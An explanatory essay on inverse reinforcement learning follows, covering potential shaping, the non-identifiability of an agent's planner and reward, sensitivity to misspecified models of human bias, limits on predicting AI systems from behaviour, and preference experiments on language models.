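Mia enjoys being in the café, while Noor enjoys setting out for it and hates leaving. We can derive Noor's rewards from Mia's by giving each place a number, here 10 for the café and 0 for home. Noor's reward for an action is Mia's reward plus 0.9 times the number of the place the action leads to, minus the number of the place where she takes it. Over a whole sequence of actions, these adjustments cancel except for the number of the starting place. They therefore change the value of every plan from the same starting place by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of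 those plans unchanged.

This operation is called *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result for agents who make mistakes. Roughly, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping, provided the observer knows the environment and how much the agent discounts the future. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general sets, such as the possible positions and speeds of a car. In this more general setting, behaviour also does not determine the rewards for events with probability zero.

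*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that an analyst can still add a rule to select one reward from those that fit. For example, the analyst could require that staying put always has a reward of 0. That rule selects Noor's rewards over Mia's, but it is a convention and gives no evidence that the agent is like Noor.

The difference matters once circumstances change. Suppose a flood closes the road, so that anyone who sets out for the café ends up back at home. Mia now gains nothing by setting out, but Noor will set out every hour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates. The observer may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and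 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that the inferred reward will carry over to new environments if the observed ones differ enough in how actions lead to states.

Agents who respond to each other raise a similar problem. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that would lead a player to respond in roughly the same way as their true one, without trying to recover the true one exactly. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one pair of strategies. For example, if a shop always charges €3 and a customer always buys, the observer can't tell whether she would still buy at €5.

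### Planner and reward

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing this. They call whatever turns an agent's reward into a policy her *planner*, which includes all her skill and biases. The observer then has to infer both the reward and the planner from the policy, and for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy.

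Mia's policy fits all of these pairs:

- She likes being in the café, and she plans perfectly.
- She dislikes being in the café exactly as much, and she always does what is worst for her.
- She cares about nothing, and she follows her routine regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action that belongs to her routine and 0 for any other, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

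Mia in the second pair has the same kind of planner as Oscar, the diner who always orders what he likes least. A perfect maximizer of a reward *R* and a perfect minimizer of −*R* have the same policy in every environment. Watching Mia during a flood would therefore distinguish her from Noor, but not from a version of herself who hates cafés and always picks what she likes least.

An assistant that picks the wrong pair could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about agents that receive corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever policy the assistant adopts, it will fall short of the best policy under some possible reward, by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

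### Would a preference for simple explanations help?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on a reward produces a policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
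2. Given a program for the policy, it takes only a few more lines to write "follow this policy regardless" and attach a reward of zero. That pair is therefore close to the simplest possible. So is the pair in which the agent gets a reward for sticking to her routine.
3. To turn any pair into its opposite, one needs only to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back. "Mia hates cafés and always fails" is therefore about as simple as "Mia likes cafés and succeeds".
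4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify how each bias affects each decision.

In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these choices has to separate the irrelevant number's influence on each price from the influence of taste, and the prices alone aren't enough to do this. People also disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais problem, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

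Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce a person's behaviour. The pair "follow this policy regardless" has to contain a program for the policy, and the shortest such program might compute what the person wants and how she plans to get it. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as its rivals. If complexity alone were an objection, it would also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since someone could always replace the laws with a list of everything that ever happens.

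But the comparison with physics does not answer the third step. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. A physicist can use either theory, so it makes no practical difference which is right. Whether Mia likes cafés or hates them does make a practical difference, because an assistant would take her to one if she likes them and keep her away if she hates them.

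The extra minus signs need not make the perverse pair longer, because a programmer can write a planner that minimizes costs as easily as one that maximizes rewards. A program that calculates a number and acts to make it small has the same length whether that number measures something the agent wants or something she wants to avoid.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, at least if a planner can inspect the program that calculates the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward that is always zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

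#### Shared assumptions and further evidence

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The two call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An observer who assumes that people don't systematically do what is worst for them can reject the idea that Mia hates cafés. The observer would need a further assumption to reject the idea that she cares about nothing and just follows a routine.

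One could also look for evidence inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards.

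If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants to win money, whereas if it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* a half, she wants to lose to him. This inference works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled with what they represent. In practice we would watch how Alice plays when she already knows Bob's hand, but that evidence helps only if we assume she isn't trying to do the opposite of what she wants.

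### When the linking law is wrong

Most methods avoid the ambiguity between planner and reward by assuming a particular planner. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too.

Random mistakes tend to average out over a long record of behaviour, but systematic ones don't. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied systematic mistakes by agents who have false beliefs or don't stick to their plans. In one of their scenarios, someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the café meal is worth 10 to him and a doughnut 7, and he divides each value by one plus the number of minutes he has to wait. At home, with the doughnut shop four minutes away and the café six, the doughnut is worth 1.40 and the meal 1.43, so he heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 7 and the meal, now two minutes away, is worth 3.33, so he goes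 in.

If a man prefers a café but gives in to temptation when he passes a doughnut shop, an observer who assumes that he plans well apart from random slips will conclude that he prefers doughnuts, and will become more certain each time he gives in. Evans and colleagues instead used Bayesian inference to estimate his preferences and biases together. For example, his taking a longer route to avoid the shop is evidence that he prefers the café and knows he is easily tempted. They asked people to interpret the same behaviour and found that people also attributed some choices to systematic errors, consistent with the model. But the method can only find biases its designers included.

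#### How much error can the inference tolerate?

Skalse and Abate identified exactly which errors in the linking law still leave the observer with a reward that has the right optimal policies. If the observer assumes that the agent plans perfectly, no errors do. Suppose Mia stays at home by mistake one morning in a hundred. An observer who thinks she never makes mistakes has to conclude that staying at home is just as good for her as going to the café.

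The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. An observer who uses it will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact frequencies. But if the observer also wants to rank all the other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the value of *β*, which measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions.

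None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much the agent discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. The result about discounting surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount rate can misjudge what an agent values. Suppose a student must choose between a party tonight, which she values at 10, and passing an exam next month, which she values at 12. She counts a reward a month away at 80% of its value, so passing is worth 9.6 to her now, and she goes to the party. An observer who thinks she counts it at 95% will infer that she values passing at no more than about 10.5. On the day of the exam, an assistant that relied on this estimate would advise her to skip the exam for a concert she values at 11, even though she values passing at 12.

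These theorems require the inferred reward to be exactly right about the best policies, so they don't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way and 1 is the distance between a reward and its opposite. They concluded that very mild errors in the linking law can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if Mia goes to the café on 50.1% of mornings, the Boltzmann-rational model implies that she slightly prefers going. If she went on 49.9% of mornings, the inferred ranking would reverse.

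The theorems concern what could go wrong, so they don't show that large errors are typical. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues that used many models of human bias from psychology. A wrong model sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. The paper also cites work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options the agent had, which in some cases had catastrophic results. An observer would make this mistake by assuming that the supermarket customer who visits only the first aisle was choosing from everything in the shop.

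#### Learning the planner from data

A computer might be able to learn the right planner if no one can write it down. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this with a flexible model of planning. In one version, they started the model close to the Boltzmann-rational one and let it adapt to the behaviour of a systematically biased agent. In another, they first used tasks with known rewards to teach the model how the agent plans, then used the model to infer rewards in other tasks. They concluded that there were significant practical difficulties.

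Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to both versions, because each relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour. One assumes that people are nearly rational, and the other assumes that someone already knows what those people want in some tasks. Both assumptions are reasonable, and researchers can check the second in an experiment by paying people for reaching a stated goal.

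### Predicting what an AI system will do

When the agent is an AI system, its developers may know what they trained it to maximize. An observer who knows this could have a good idea of the system's goal and still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing what the system believes.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, analyse this case. They assume that the system has learned the true effects of its actions in one environment and chooses what it believes is best. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for patients whose recovery also depends on their blood pressure:

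| | Patients with good blood pressure (2 in 5) | Other patients (3 in 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | half do well | a third do well |
| Treatment B | all do well | a third do well |

Now suppose doctors use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. Treatment A could help anywhere from one patient in five to four in five, and treatment B anywhere from two in five to all of them. A system that had learned everything in the table could believe that A was better or that B was.

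Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision after this kind of change if and only if the best that decision could do, given the data, is worse than the worst some other decision could do. Suppose instead that four in five patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and that all of them did well with treatment B and none with treatment A. B would then help at least 80% of the new patients and A at most 20%, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose A.

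This gives a limited safety guarantee. An observer may be able to rule out a particular harmful action without knowing exactly what the system will do. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the system believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

### Language models as choosers

Researchers can also run choice experiments on language models. Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide a series of budgets in tasks about risk, delay, sharing and food. They tested its answers for consistency with utility maximization, as Choi and colleagues did with their Dutch participants. The model's answers were more consistent than those of human subjects, but how consistent they were depended on how the researchers worded the choices. The model is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current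 models.

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Qwen families, which of two outcomes they preferred. They then looked for a utility function that fit the answers to many such questions. More capable models gave more coherent answers, and *Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems emerge in these models as they improve.

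Coherence over many outcomes is a substantial finding, because a utility function is very unlikely to fit random choices. With ten outcomes, the chance that random choices between all 45 pairs form a ranking is about one in ten million.

Coherent answers could still come from the design of the questions. Suppose a model always picks whichever outcome is listed first. If the experimenter lists each pair alphabetically, the model's answers will form a perfect ranking, with A above B and B above C, even though its choices depend only on position. Asking each question in both orders exposes this, because the model then picks each outcome half the time. But averaging the two orders makes the model look indifferent, and indifference is also a coherent preference. An experimenter should therefore report how often answers change with the order, as well as how well the averages fit a coherent set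 of preferences.

Wording causes a related problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that language models' answers to questions about cultural values were unstable when the questions were presented differently. If a small change in wording reverses an answer, the observer has to decide whether the two wordings describe one option or two, as with the diner's steaks.

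Mazeika and colleagues ask whether language models have values that shape their decisions or are "merely parroting opinions". Coherent answers don't settle this, because a model would also give them if it imitated one person with firm and consistent views, or if it had learned what a thoughtful assistant is expected to reply. A stronger test would fit the utilities to a model's stated choices and then use them to predict how it acts, for example when it has to divide limited time between two tasks. If the predictions failed, the utilities would describe little more than how the model answers questionnaires.

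### Reasons and norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that much research on making AI systems serve people relies too heavily on preferences. It proposes modelling people's reasons and norms as well, and holding an AI system to standards appropriate to its social role instead of having it satisfy somebody's preferences.

Sen's polite guest shows why this might help. An assistant that watches her take the medium slice of cake from three could infer that she likes medium slices best. If it later serves her from a plate with only a small and a medium slice, it will give her the medium one, which she would consider rude to take. An assistant that knew the norm against taking the largest slice would give her the small one. However, a reward function can also represent her behaviour if it includes a reward for being polite, just as Dietrich and List's bundles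 of properties can include politeness. The example is therefore an objection to leaving features like politeness out of the reward function, more than to using reward functions at all.

Norms are more distinctive when they limit how an assistant should act on the preferences it has inferred. An AI system that prepares tax returns should report a client's income correctly even if it has excellent evidence that the client would prefer otherwise. It can also do the job well without knowing much about the client's utility function.

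Adding norms to a theory of choice makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour, because norms can't be observed directly and following one can look just like wanting other people's esteem. But people also state norms, teach them to children, and criticize those who break them. Such evidence is often missing for preferences, and it lets an observer learn a good deal about norms without inferring everything from people's choices.

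Someone still has to decide which norms an AI system should follow, and people disagree about that. Methods that rely only on preferences face the same difficulty, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that they too need assumptions about what counts as rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards openly, which would at least let people object to them.
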